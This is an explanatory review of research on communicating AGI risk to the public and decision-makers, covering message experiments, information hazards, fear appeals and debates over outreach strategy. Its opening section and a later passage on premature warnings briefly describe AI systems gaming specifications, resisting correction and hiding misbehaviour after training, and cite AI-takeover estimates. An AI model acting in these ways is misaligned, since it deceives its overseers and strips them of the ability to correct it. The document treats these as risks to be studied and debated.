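# Communicating AGI risk to the public and decision-makers: what research has established about its value, dangers and methods

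## The question raised in 2022 and what would count as an answer

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can, though sources differ on the exact threshold. Several companies are trying to build it, and some of their leaders have joined outside researchers in warning that it could lead to human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's control over its own future. Writers on the subject call such outcomes existential risks.

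The main worry is technical. Developers do not write out a modern AI system's behaviour rule by rule. They train the system by adjusting a vast number of numerical settings until its outputs score well on some measure, then test the result. A system can score well in ways nobody intended, following the letter of an instruction while defeating its purpose, which researchers call specification gaming. With a weak system, someone can notice the fault and correct it. A system better than people at planning, programming and persuasion might pursue a wrong goal and also keep anyone from correcting it. Ruling this out is called the alignment problem, and nobody yet knows how to do it. Even if someone solved it, a state could still turn AGI into a weapon, or a few people could use it to seize and keep power.

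Opinions on the likelihood vary widely. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote in *Ten AI safety projects I'd like people to work on* (2025) that there is "a real chance" that AI capable of causing a catastrophe, even extinction, will arrive within a decade. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and many economists disagree.

### Why tell anyone

Outreach means any deliberate effort to tell people outside the field about AGI risk, from a briefing for one lawmaker to an advertising campaign. The usual argument for it is that a technical solution may come too late. Laws and international agreements would then have to limit the risk, and those need support from officials and perhaps from voters.

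In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (2026), the head of the think tank CeSIA argues for briefing decision-makers. The post argues that good safety practices already exist but companies do not follow them, because the people who could enforce them mostly do not believe there is a problem. It estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic AI risk. That estimate is a guess, and the post declares an interest, since CeSIA exists to hold such conversations. Noah C. Wilson argues for communicating with the general public, on the grounds that the big shifts in how societies handled existential dangers came when public sentiment changed and institutions had to respond.

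According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026), most people in AI safety spent years talking mainly to each other, to company executives and to the policymakers they could reach directly, partly because they feared that publicity would set off a race to build AGI.

### The 2022 essay

In 2022, before ChatGPT was released, Ines, then an undergraduate in computational social science at University College Dublin, entered the essay *Expanding communication about AGI risks* in Open Philanthropy's Cause Exploration Prizes contest. It appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out where money and effort do the most good. Ines assumed that the danger was real and asked whether anyone should tell people about it and, if so, whom.

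It identified three audiences. Ines argued that direct work with government suits technical or very specific requests, but that a politician has little reason to fight powerful companies over an issue that neither voters nor journalists care about. Experts and other credible figures can lend weight to the argument. AI researchers are the obvious candidates, but many have a conflict of interest because they are bringing AGI closer, so neuroscientists, psychologists or philosophers might be easier to persuade. The general public can matter even where experts disagree. For example, public concern helped bring about bans on genetically modified crops and shutdowns of nuclear plants. Members of the public are also customers of the AI companies, and friends and relatives of the companies' staff.

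Ines then listed what researchers ought to find out. In shortened form, the eight items are:

1. whether concerned citizens can have some reliable way to tell helpful AI policies from useless or harmful ones, probably by deferring to someone;
2. which explanations of the alignment problem, and of other AGI risks, make sense to a layperson in focus groups or surveys;
3. how to present AGI safety so that it appeals across party lines, and how climate change and vaccines came to divide people;
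4. what close, ethnographic study of the target groups would reveal;
5. how the public influenced policy on genetically modified food without an expert consensus behind it and against large commercial interests;
6. why people came to fear some technologies and not others;
7. why existing media coverage of AGI safety had not produced widespread concern;
8. how different approaches to public communication compare in effectiveness.

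The essay also named ways that outreach could do harm, including ridicule and partisan division. It closed by claiming that rigorous research was lacking on the value, dangers and methods of communicating AGI risk. Ines based this claim on several months of informal conversations with alignment researchers and with people at a handful of institutes and Google. Such conversations are a reasonable way to learn what a small field is doing, but they are less thorough than a literature search. The claim was probably close to right about AGI, but risk communication in general was already an old academic subject, with decades of work on health and industrial hazards.

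The proposed remedy was to research and act at the same time, through pilots, feedback and gradual scaling, because settling every uncertainty first "could take a decade". Ines also announced an AGI Safety Communications Initiative that year, a small group that was still deciding whether a public campaign was a good idea. It planned working sessions in Oxford in September 2022 and Prague in October, and was looking for one or two facilitators at $2,000 to $3,000 a month for three months.

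### Four years of working from instinct

Evidence began to appear piecemeal soon afterwards. The forum's index of posts, *Public communication on AI safety*, lists surveys of American opinion and a test of recent media items, both from spring 2023, and a January 2024 study of whether fear is productive. But this evidence was hard to find. When Yanni asked in *Does anyone know who is testing AI Safety public outreach messaging* which messages people remember, like or act on, the person who answered knew of only one study.

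Complaints about a shortage of research have continued after the shortage ended. Hazell's 2025 list included a call for a communications consultancy that would begin with research on messages, frames (the aspect of a subject that a message puts first, such as jobs or extinction) and messengers. In 2026 Ben Matthews, who co-founded a marketing agency for nonprofits, wrote in *Common Signals*, a funding request on the crowdfunding site Manifund, that people explaining AI to the public "mostly work from instinct". Matthews wanted up to $58,000 to test messages and messengers on about 2,000 American adults, and no funder had yet bid. Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, made a stronger claim in another Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, saying that "virtually no empirical research" existed on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

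Both were asking for money to fill the gap they described, so they may have overstated it. By then the Seismic Foundation had ranked competing themes in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which Matthews cites. In August 2026 the FrameWorks Institute published *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, a research-based guide for advocates, though it covers topics such as education, housing and labour. So the claim of "no research" is no longer accurate. It is harder to say whether the existing research answers the 2022 question, because "does outreach work?" is several questions.

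### From a message to a lower risk

*Best practices for risk communication from the academic literature*, a review written for organisations that work on existential risk, gives "inform people about AI risk" as an example of a goal too vague to be useful. The goal doesn't specify an audience or an action, so nobody could tell whether a campaign had met it. The review also distinguishes building understanding from changing behaviour, earning trust for institutions and involving people in decisions, since a message might achieve the first and fail at the other three.

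For AGI the hoped-for sequence is longer, and most outreach depends on something like this:

exposure → understanding → risk perception → policy support → salience → action → policy → lower risk

Someone sees or hears a message and understands it. They then judge the danger to be more likely or more serious (risk perception), and tell a pollster that they favour a regulator or a pause (policy support). They rank the issue higher among the most important problems (salience) and act on it, for example by writing to a representative or changing their vote. If enough people do this, the government adopts a policy that makes a catastrophe less likely.

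Each step can fail. Social Change Lab's proposal starts from what it calls a mobilisation gap, meaning that majorities tell pollsters they are concerned about AI and want stronger rules, yet few join a campaign. CeSIA's head points to another failure, that people express concern when a pollster asks about AI but seldom mention it when asked what is on their minds. *Which audience is most neglected in AI safety communications* (2026) describes the step from public attitudes to outcomes as "contested and unmeasured", and as the one most worth studying, because nobody can sensibly divide money between audiences without knowing how attitudes affect outcomes.

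People can also skip steps. In the first round of Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), respondents backed six policies whether or not they worried about future AI catastrophes. If that holds more widely, a campaign could win support for a law without frightening anyone, and a study's finding of more fear would not by itself show more support.

The route is shorter for decision-makers. CeSIA's head describes four steps: a policymaker knows that serious people see a large problem, then believes it, then pushes for safety, then keeps pushing when doing so requires a sacrifice. Staff at the AI companies may not need informing. According to the post on neglected audiences, they already know the arguments, but commercial competition keeps them from acting on them.

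### How a study shows that a message did anything

Suppose 1,000 people take part in a survey. A computer picks 500 of them at random to read an article about AGI risk. The other 500, the control group, read an article of similar length on another topic. Everyone then estimates the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that AI will cause human extinction. The control group's average is 20 percent, and the average for readers of the AGI article is 25 percent.

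Because participants were randomly assigned what to read, the groups should be similar in age, politics and prior worry, apart from chance differences, so the article is the likely cause of the five-point gap. To compare the result with a study that used a seven-point scale, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the SD here is 25 points, the effect size is 5 ÷ 25, or 0.2 SD. This is a small but real shift, which would put the average reader of the article at about the 58th percentile of the control group.

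Chance gives such figures a margin of error. With 500 people in each group, the margin is roughly three points either way, so a measured gap of five points means the true effect plausibly lies between two and eight. With 50 in each group, the margin is about ten points, and we could conclude very little from the same gap. Sample size matters because persuasion is usually weak. CeSIA's head cites a trial by the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, on a subject other than AI, in which ten-minute doorstep conversations moved attitudes by about 0.08 SD. That is two points on the scale above, and a study would need about 2,450 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Matthews's planned sample of 2,000, split among several messages, would probably miss an effect of that size.

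Without random assignment, the main problem is self-selection. People who attend a talk on AI risk may have been worried already, so their worry afterwards is weak evidence of the talk's effect. Surveying the same people before and after helps somewhat, but a change could still come from that week's news, and people who choose to attend may be unusually easy to persuade.

Random assignment does not prevent demand effects or selective reporting. Someone who has just read an alarming article and is then asked how worried they are can guess what answer the researcher hopes for, and may give it. This demand effect can make a message look more effective than it is. Researchers try to limit it by hiding the study's purpose, asking again weeks later, or recording what people do instead of what they say. Selective reporting occurs when, for example, a researcher asks ten questions and reports only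 the one whose answers changed. If the message had no effect and the ten answers were unrelated to each other, the chance of at least one falsely "significant" result at the usual 5% threshold would still be about 40%. Preregistration, which means publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, makes selective reporting visible.

The first risk Social Change Lab lists for its own project is that messages that work in controlled settings may not mobilise anyone outside them. A field experiment addresses this risk by randomising messages among people who are not answering a research survey, for instance by sending different letters to different lawmakers and counting the replies.

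The main kinds of study therefore reach different parts of the sequence.

| Kind of study | What it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised survey experiment | Effects on understanding, risk perception and policy support; sometimes a small action, such as signing a petition | Whether the change lasts, or would occur outside a survey |
| Message ranking or focus group | Which messages people find convincing | Whether any message changed their views |
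| Before-and-after measurement | Changes in an audience, often one that chose to come | How much of the change the talk or film caused |
| Opinion poll | Levels of risk perception, policy support and salience | What caused them |
| Field experiment | Action in ordinary life | Whether the action altered a policy |
| Political record or historical case | The path from public concern to policy | Which of many simultaneous causes mattered |

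None of these covers the last step, from policy to lower risk, for which there is only judgement. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tentatively put the chance of an AI takeover at about 45% if companies carry on with roughly today's effort, and at about 7% under a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. Greenblatt has since revised the estimate towards a smaller reduction. A campaign could succeed at every earlier step and still win a law that does nothing for safety, so the first item on the 2022 list, how citizens can tell a good policy from a bad one, is about more than messaging.

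## Arguments that outreach helps and arguments that it backfires

Supporters of outreach expect safety research to come too late, and Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* adds that competing companies will not slow down by choice. That leaves governments to slow them down, but the companies lobby governments hard. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a network of campaign funds called Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million to back pro-AI candidates and oppose others. The 2022 essay argued that lawmakers need voters behind them to withstand this kind of opposition. *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, by Trippenbach and co-authors, adds that when the public ranks an issue low, elites and institutions mostly decide the outcome.

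The 2022 essay also argued that advocates should reach people before enthusiasts for faster AI do, because it is easier to help someone form an opinion than to change one. This argument is weaker now. ChatGPT brought AI to nearly everyone's attention a few months after the essay, and by 2025, according to Trippenbach and co-authors, about 60% of people in various polls said that losing control of AI concerned them. People may not yet have formed opinions on particular measures, such as a treaty, but on AI in general advocates now mostly have to change minds or give existing worries more weight.

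Supporters also hope that social pressure will reach AGI developers. The 2022 essay suggested that building AGI could become a low-status job, and pointed to Google employees whose protests had hampered projects for the Pentagon and for Chinese censors. Katja Grace takes the idea further in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, published by AI Impacts, the research group she founded. Social norms can restrain people without a treaty, which is why almost nobody wears Victorian clothes in the street, even people who find them beautiful. Grace argues that if enough people came to see AGI research as bad, some researchers would stay out of it without being convinced themselves. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher whom Grace quotes, disagrees. He expects that people like jobs and cures too much to restrict research, and that trying to do so would turn AI researchers against safety advocates. Grace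 replies that those researchers do not want to destroy the world either. Counts of resignations and job applications would be better evidence on this question than further argument.

### Quiet work or plain speech

People who accept all of this still disagree about whom to tell. For years most advocates worked inside governments and companies. Transformer credits these advocates with parts of President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, the UK's AI Security Institute and some testing requirements in the EU's AI Act. The Trump administration rescinded the order, and by November 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay the Act.

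In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht defends the quiet approach despite those losses. Leicht thinks existing public support is valuable because nobody organised it. In 2025, 99 senators voted to strike a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws, after figures on the populist right such as Steve Bannon opposed it. Had safety funders built that opposition, Leicht argues, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as astroturf, a paid campaign posing as a grassroots one. Leicht prefers expert advocacy alongside narrow groups that speak for a real constituency, such as artists worried about copyright or the youth organisation Encode.

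The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) set out nearly the opposite strategy. It wants the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and it doubts that ordinary political bargaining could produce anything so drastic. It argues that politicians who hear a diluted warning will bargain away a bill's provisions one by one, but might not if they believe the technology would kill their own children. MIRI adds that many other organisations already speak cautiously and that audiences can tell when someone is managing them. It expects to lose some invitations in the short term because of its bluntness.

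MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has tried to support this with cases. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dispute over SB 1047, a Californian bill that would have required annual safety reports from AI companies. Soares had urged the bill's drafters to talk openly about extinction. The drafters did not, and the governor vetoed the bill. One of them concluded that a slightly weaker bill might have survived. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary interference in a growing industry, because anyone who feared extinction would ask for more than annual reports. He admits that the episode is consistent with both explanations, so it doesn't favour either.

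The grantmaker Holden Karnofsky takes a position between these. *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, a 2023 post on Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, encourages almost anyone to talk about AI risk but warns against slogans. Karnofsky's standard is that listeners should come away able to argue competently about the issue in detail, which probably rules out most advertising.

### Ridicule

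An argument about AGI that sounds absurd could make people more dismissive. People who are half persuaded may also keep quiet for fear of looking foolish. Nate Soares says that several members of Congress praised *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his 2025 book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, but that none would yet do so publicly.

Soares thinks speakers invite ridicule by sounding ashamed of what they believe, and offers the book's early reception as evidence. Of about seven national security professionals whom he and his co-author approached, five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. That is better than many people would have guessed, but it comes from a selected group. Most elected officials and most people working in AI declined to comment, and famous strangers seldom replied. A commenter on the post added that people are often told to attend to some tiny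 chance because the stakes are enormous, and have learned to ignore such appeals. Soares agrees, and says that anyone who thinks the chance is substantial should say so.

In a fair test, one group would hear a warning in a confident voice, a second would hear the same warning in an apologetic voice, and a third would hear nothing about AI. If either warning made its listeners take the danger less seriously than the third group did, ridicule would be a real harm. Comparing the two voices would show whether Soares's remedy works.

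### Partisan division

If one party adopts AGI risk as its cause, the other may oppose it automatically, and campaigners would lose half the legislature regardless of the merits. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AGI development, told Transformer that this had happened to climate change in America and that AI campaigners had to avoid it "at all costs". PauseAI tries to avoid it by making a single demand that people can support for their own reasons. The coalition against the 2025 moratorium shows that opposition to an AI measure can cross party lines, but that coalition formed around a single vote. Political records and polls can show whether the gap between the parties' supporters widens over several years. Researchers can look for an early sign of partisan division by attributing the same message to a Democrat or a Republican in an experiment and testing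 whether the other party's voters turn against it.

### Advertising AGI's power

The most serious objection to outreach is that it may speed up the thing it warns about. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) calls the general problem an information hazard, which he defines as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Two of his subtypes, summarised in *Types of information hazards*, fit AGI. An idea hazard arises when a general idea is dangerous even without technical details, and an attention hazard arises when drawing attention to something already known raises the risk.

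In Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes how this could happen in one conversation. Someone tries to convince a friend that AI could be enormously powerful and that building it carelessly could be disastrous. The first claim is easier to understand, and the friend has to accept it before the second matters. So the friend goes away believing only that AI will be powerful, and sets out to make sure the right country builds it first. Karnofsky calls this focus on who builds it first the competition frame, and contrasts it with the caution frame, in which everyone may lose. He says he has seen this happen in several significant cases, but gives no details, and he worries most about national security officials.

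Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, claims that it has already happened on a large scale. Peter Thiel, the first investor in the AI company DeepMind, met its founder at an event held by the institute that became MIRI. Elon Musk and Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference of the Future of Life Institute and helped found OpenAI months later. Ben Landau-Taylor predicts that governments will respond in the same way, by developing AI for military purposes once someone has persuaded them of its importance. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, likewise holds that people who wanted to slow AI sped it up by insisting that AGI was near. Companies may benefit as well: Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that extinction warnings double as advertisements for the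 technology's power. (The related complaint that such talk distracts from present harms, which Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, makes, is one that experiments can test.)

This history is suggestive, but it doesn't show what would have happened without the outreach. Early safety advocates did have connections to the founders of AI companies, but ambitious engineers might have started similar companies a year or two later anyway. Karnofsky mentions the view that raising awareness has done net harm and rejects it. The hazard also depends on how many people already know about AGI. A warning in 2013 could introduce an investor to the idea, but AI companies now publicize it themselves, so one more article for the general public adds little to the hazard.

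Grace's reply is that a race makes sense only on certain beliefs. Suppose two countries each decide whether to build AGI. Building costs 1 unit, and a country that builds alone takes 10 units from the other. If AGI is safe, each country does better by building, whatever the other does. Now suppose that any building brings a 50% chance of destroying everything, at a cost of 10 units to each country. The average results for country A are then:

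| | B does not build | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1 | −6 |
| **A does not build** | 0 | −10 |

A now does best by copying B, so if both hold back, neither has a reason to start. By the same calculation, whatever B does, A does better to build if the chance of destruction is below 45% and to hold back if it is above 90%. Between those figures, A does best by copying B. AI Impacts says the numbers are made up, and Grace's more elaborate models are also sensitive to their assumptions.

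In the game, a warning that AGI could destroy its builders raises players' estimates of the chance of destruction and makes restraint more attractive. But if players hear only that AGI is powerful, and come to think that building alone would win 20 units instead of 10, building alone remains worthwhile until the chance of destruction reaches about 63%. Grace's defence of outreach therefore works only if the audience understands that AGI is dangerous as well as powerful.

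*The AGI Awakeness Valley of Doom* applies a similar idea to the American government. An unaware government might still slow AI down because voters fear for their jobs, and a fully aware one might seek a treaty. A half-aware government sees AI as a decisive weapon and China as a rival, so it races to build it first. If so, a briefing that moves officials part of the way could be worse than no briefing, even if a longer one would have helped. The post concedes that "awake" combines several things, including whether officials believe in superintelligence, how urgently they treat it and whether they see China or the AI as the threat. Researchers would have to measure these separately. After a briefing, it would be most useful to ask officials whether they want to build faster, build more carefully or negotiate a halt. A shift towards building faster would support the objection, even if officials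 also became more concerned.

### Support for the wrong policy

A frightened public might demand something useless. The 2022 essay distinguished three cases. People might support a measure that makes matters worse, for instance by letting a more reckless developer take the lead. They might obstruct a good measure because a company tells them it is dangerous. Or they might spend their political energy on something harmless but irrelevant.

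AlgorithmWatch's *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* describes a possible example. In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that large AI companies had designed. A few months after that, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. This shows that a politician can accept the warning without accepting binding rules, but not that the warning caused von der Leyen's preference for voluntary rules. Lobbying and fear of falling behind America could have produced the same result.

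Leicht thinks a mass movement would make this worse, because useful policies change as the technology does, while movements change their demands slowly. Members who joined for one demand feel betrayed when leaders drop it. A movement that had formed around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, would now be asking for something unworkable. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Leicht also expects more popular causes, such as hostility to big technology companies, to take over the movement.

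To guard against empty laws, the 2022 essay proposed a board of respected experts that would rate policies in public, though someone would first have to persuade people to trust it. PauseAI asks for one simple thing that does not depend on technical thresholds. MIRI expects that a lawmaker who understands the danger will recognise a law that fails to address it. Researchers could test MIRI's claim fairly cheaply by showing people a message and then measuring their support for a mix of policies that specialists consider useful and policies they consider empty. If support rose equally for all of them, the message would have produced a general appetite for regulation, which a company could satisfy with an empty law.

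### Fear and the three barriers

Even an accurate and well-aimed warning might make people look away. Trippenbach and co-authors give three psychological reasons to expect this from extinction messages.

Terror management theory holds that reminders of death cause deep anxiety, and that people defend themselves by clinging to their existing worldview and dismissing the reminder. If so, a title like *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would attract people's attention but then lead them to reject the message.

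People tend to underestimate exponential growth because they extend it in a straight line. Something that doubles every year grows to 32 times its original size in five years, but a person who adds the first year's gain each year expects it to reach only six times. A scenario in which AI speeds up its own development can therefore feel unrealistic.

People remember and engage with information better when it connects with their own lives. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, and for many people the nearest comparison is a film, so a takeover is much harder to imagine than a child becoming attached to a chatbot.

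Trippenbach and co-authors conclude that campaigners should mobilise people around nearer harms, chiefly to jobs and children, and use the resulting pressure to win rules that also reduce the larger risks. Transformer quotes Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, similarly arguing that economic worries can lead to discussion of extinction risk. Leicht's worry that other causes could take over the campaign applies strongly here, because a law written for displaced workers may do nothing about loss of control over AI.

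The three reasons are plausible, but each comes from general psychology, and applying them to AGI messages is an inference. The evidence for the first is also weaker than it looks. Richard Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated a classic terror management experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and did not reproduce the effect, though supporters of the theory dispute how the project chose its data. The second barrier mostly affects how soon people expect the danger, and a speaker can avoid it by stating the end point instead of asking the audience to calculate it.

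A result from climate research counts against the third. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested whether parents became more supportive of climate policy after reading an AI-written letter from a person in the future. Among 1,654 participants, neither a generic nor a personalised letter raised policy support or donations more than a factual report did. Adding personal detail is evidently not enough, at least for climate. *The As-If Machine* (2026), an experiment on American science funding, has a design that AGI researchers could borrow. Participants spent about six minutes working with an AI to write an account of their own medical care in which cuts to training grants had left them waiting 14 months for a specialist appointment. One comparison group read a conventional persuasive story. Another did the same kind of joint writing without any policy content, so the novelty of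 writing with an AI could not explain a difference.

Trippenbach and co-authors also address a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that they credit with raising public concern. They attribute its effect to the fact that viewers knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War. They may be right, but this implies that a message about mass death can work under some conditions. Psychologists who study health campaigns have spent decades working out those conditions.

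In the best-known early experiment, published in 1965, Howard Leventhal, Robert Singer and Susan Jones gave Yale students leaflets about tetanus, some more frightening than others. Some students also received a map showing the health centre and a suggestion to plan when they would go. About 28% of these students got vaccinated, compared with 3% of the others. Only about 60 students were in this comparison, so the exact percentages mean little. The more frightening leaflets changed attitudes more but did not lead to more vaccinations.

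In 1992, Kim Witte turned such findings into a theory, the extended parallel process model. In this model, people who hear a warning judge how serious the threat is to them and whether they can do anything effective about it. If both the threat and the remedy seem real, they act to control the danger. If the threat seems real but they see no effective remedy, they control their fear instead by denying the problem, avoiding the subject or resenting the messenger.

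A 2015 meta-analysis by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 127 articles with about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by 0.29 standard deviations on average, and by more when they told people how to avert the danger. The analysis found no conditions in which fear backfired. In a 2013 review of a smaller and stricter set of studies, Gjalt-Jorn Peters and colleagues found that threats changed behaviour only when people also felt able to respond. The two reviews differ on how much a warning achieves without a remedy, but both support including one.

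It is hard to offer individuals a remedy for AGI risk. A vaccination protects the person who gets it, but a letter to a representative protects people only if thousands of others write too and the government then acts. MIRI proposes a worldwide halt, which ordinary readers cannot carry out. The health research therefore supports plain warnings less strongly than its averages suggest. It also points to a different explanation for the weak response that Trippenbach and co-authors describe. People may have ignored extinction warnings because nobody gave them anything useful to do. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* points out that almost no major AI safety organisation has tried activism or coalition-building, so three years without a mass movement is weak evidence about whether the message works.

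An experiment with four groups could separate these explanations. Two groups would read about extinction and two about jobs, and one group in each pair would also get a specific, believable action to take. If the extinction message worked only with the action, the health researchers would be right. If it failed both with and without the action, Trippenbach and co-authors would have the better case.

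A few people may react to fear with violence. *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026) reports an attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home in April 2026 and a rise in threats against AI companies. The man charged in the Altman case has pleaded not guilty. The article links the threats to growing opposition to AI in general, so it's unclear how much extinction warnings contributed. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that confrontational tactics can help a cause by getting it noticed, but violence can taint a whole movement. PauseAI and other groups have condemned violence.

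### Warnings that seem premature

Forecasters who name a year risk their reputation if it passes without the predicted event. Karnofsky worries that warnings could also lose credibility gradually. In his scenario, companies respond to some alarming incidents by training their systems to misbehave less often, concern fades, and people decide that the problem is solved. If the training has only taught the systems to hide their misbehaviour, the public will have stopped listening to warnings when they are still needed.

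Axios published *Doomers have lost the AI fight* in 2024, when Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI, less than two years after ChatGPT had brought AI risk to wide attention. Yet Serazio was still arguing about extinction warnings in *Fortune* in October 2026. It is mildly reassuring that the topic clearly outlasted Axios' verdict, but this is little evidence about the credibility of individual forecasters, which nobody seems to have tracked.

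The usual advice is to avoid dates and describe conditions instead, such as the point at which AI can do most AI research by itself. This protects the speaker's credibility, but it may remove the urgency, since people can easily put off acting on a danger that has no date. Researchers could test which effect is larger by giving some people a dated warning and others an undated one, then asking them after the date whether they would believe the same source again.

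### When a small chance of harm outweighs a larger chance of good

These failure modes can make a campaign harmful on average even if it is more likely to help than to backfire. In an invented example, a campaign has a 10% chance of cutting the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, a 2% chance of raising it by 3 points, and otherwise no effect. The expected benefit is 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 points and the expected harm is 0.02 × 3 = 0.06 points, so the campaign lowers the risk by 0.04 points on average. If the chance of harm is 4%, the expected harm is 0.12 points and the campaign raises the risk by 0.02 points on average. Expected harm equals expected benefit when the chance of harm is about 3.3%.

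No one can say from experience whether the true figure is 2% or 4%. Even if researchers could observe whether each campaign had raised the risk, they would need to watch nearly 500 similar campaigns to tell the two figures apart reliably. This helps to explain why small differences in judgement about a rare harm are enough to make thoughtful people with the same facts disagree about outreach.

It also shows how much research could be worth. Suppose the organisers think 2% and 4% equally likely. Running the campaign without further study has an expected gain of 0.01 points. If a study could establish which figure was right, they would run the campaign in the good case and cancel it in the bad one, for an expected gain of 0.02 points. The study would therefore double the project's expected value if waiting for it did not weaken the campaign, and would still add value if waiting reduced the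 campaign's effect by less than half. A real study would be less decisive and so worth less, which is a reason to prefer quick pilots to years of preparation.

Researchers cannot measure the overall chance of harm directly, but they can measure the steps that lead to it. Most importantly, they should record what people want done after hearing a message as well as how worried they are, because people who are more worried may still support a race to build AGI or an ineffective law, or may despair. They should also examine effects on particular groups as well as the average, because a message that makes a thousand voters slightly more cautious but persuades one defence official to try to build AGI first could count as a success in a survey and still raise the risk.

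## Randomised experiments: what reading about AI risk does to people's views

Reading a warning about AI usually makes people somewhat more worried about it. The size of the increase depends on the length of the text and how researchers ask the question, and the added worry may not affect people's priorities or behaviour. The evidence comes from a small set of experiments between 2020 and 2026, mostly on Americans who answer online surveys for pay.

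### From one sentence to a packet of articles

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) describes one of the earliest tests, in which the warning about AI was a single sentence. In March 2020, 1,936 American adults read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI "could spell the end of humanity", some read that it could solve many of the world's problems, some read both sentences, and a control group read only the definition. Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, publicly funding research on it, and banning it. The researchers combined the answers into an index of support for AI from 0 to 4.

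Average support was 2.50 in the control group and 2.41 among people who read the warning. That gap could easily be chance, but it could also be a small real effect, because the study had about 480 people in each group and could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.17 points or more. The optimistic sentence produced significantly more support than the warning, with an average of 2.59. Some participants also saw pictures. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who read the warning next to images of the menacing machines in the *Terminator* and *Avengers* films, though the images had no clear effect by themselves.

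Longer texts may have larger effects. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 97 Americans excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks, including a passage that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons. After reading this "Doomsday" packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The answers about society were about 147,000 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not, and the answers about safety testing were about 37 times more probable (these ratios are called Bayes factors).

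These numbers are less decisive than they look. Hou and colleagues compared the same people before and after reading, without a control group, although the other 718 participants read neutral articles and could have served as one. Readers could also guess what the researchers expected. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys, so the gloomier answers in the second may be due to the questions rather than the reading. The result on society is firmer because that question stayed the same.

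The result was inconclusive for the belief closest to AGI risk, that people could lose control of AI. Participants rated statements such as that humans may be unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI, but a sample of 97 people was too small to distinguish a modest change from none. An alarming text may therefore turn people against AI in general without convincing them of the specific danger it describes.

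The main part of the experiment tested the effect of describing AI in human terms. Some of the 718 other participants read articles that used such terms, for example saying that software "thinks" and "makes decisions", and the rest read the same articles without them. The wording made little or no difference to almost every answer, so advocates who worry about such vocabulary can probably worry less, at least about the effect of a single reading.

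### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Lennard and others object that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this the distraction hypothesis. The objection became prominent in 2023, when safety advocates circulated open letters about the dangers of superintelligence. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), critics accused well-known signatories of trying to shut out competitors or of ignoring urgent humanitarian and environmental harms. Others pointed out that some signatories ran AI companies and could have paused the work themselves.

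The same year, an editorial in *Nature* told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". It compared such talk to a magician's sleight of hand, in a passage quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). Much like Serazio, it argued that the image of an all-powerful machine helps technology firms, and it added that this image weakens the case for regulating them.

The hypothesis is that the public will care less about bias or lost jobs after hearing about extinction, and that legislators, journalists and funders will spend too much of their limited time and money on a speculative problem.

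Price replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and that sensible regulation has to deal with both. The two are also connected, because decisions about today's systems may limit later choices. Price answers the concern about limited resources by arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve attention. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price treats that as a crude upper limit on the risk anyone should accept from a technology that might kill everyone. Dismissing the danger would therefore require extreme confidence. Price, like Soares, faces the complaint that such reasoning exploits tiny chances, and responds that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny.

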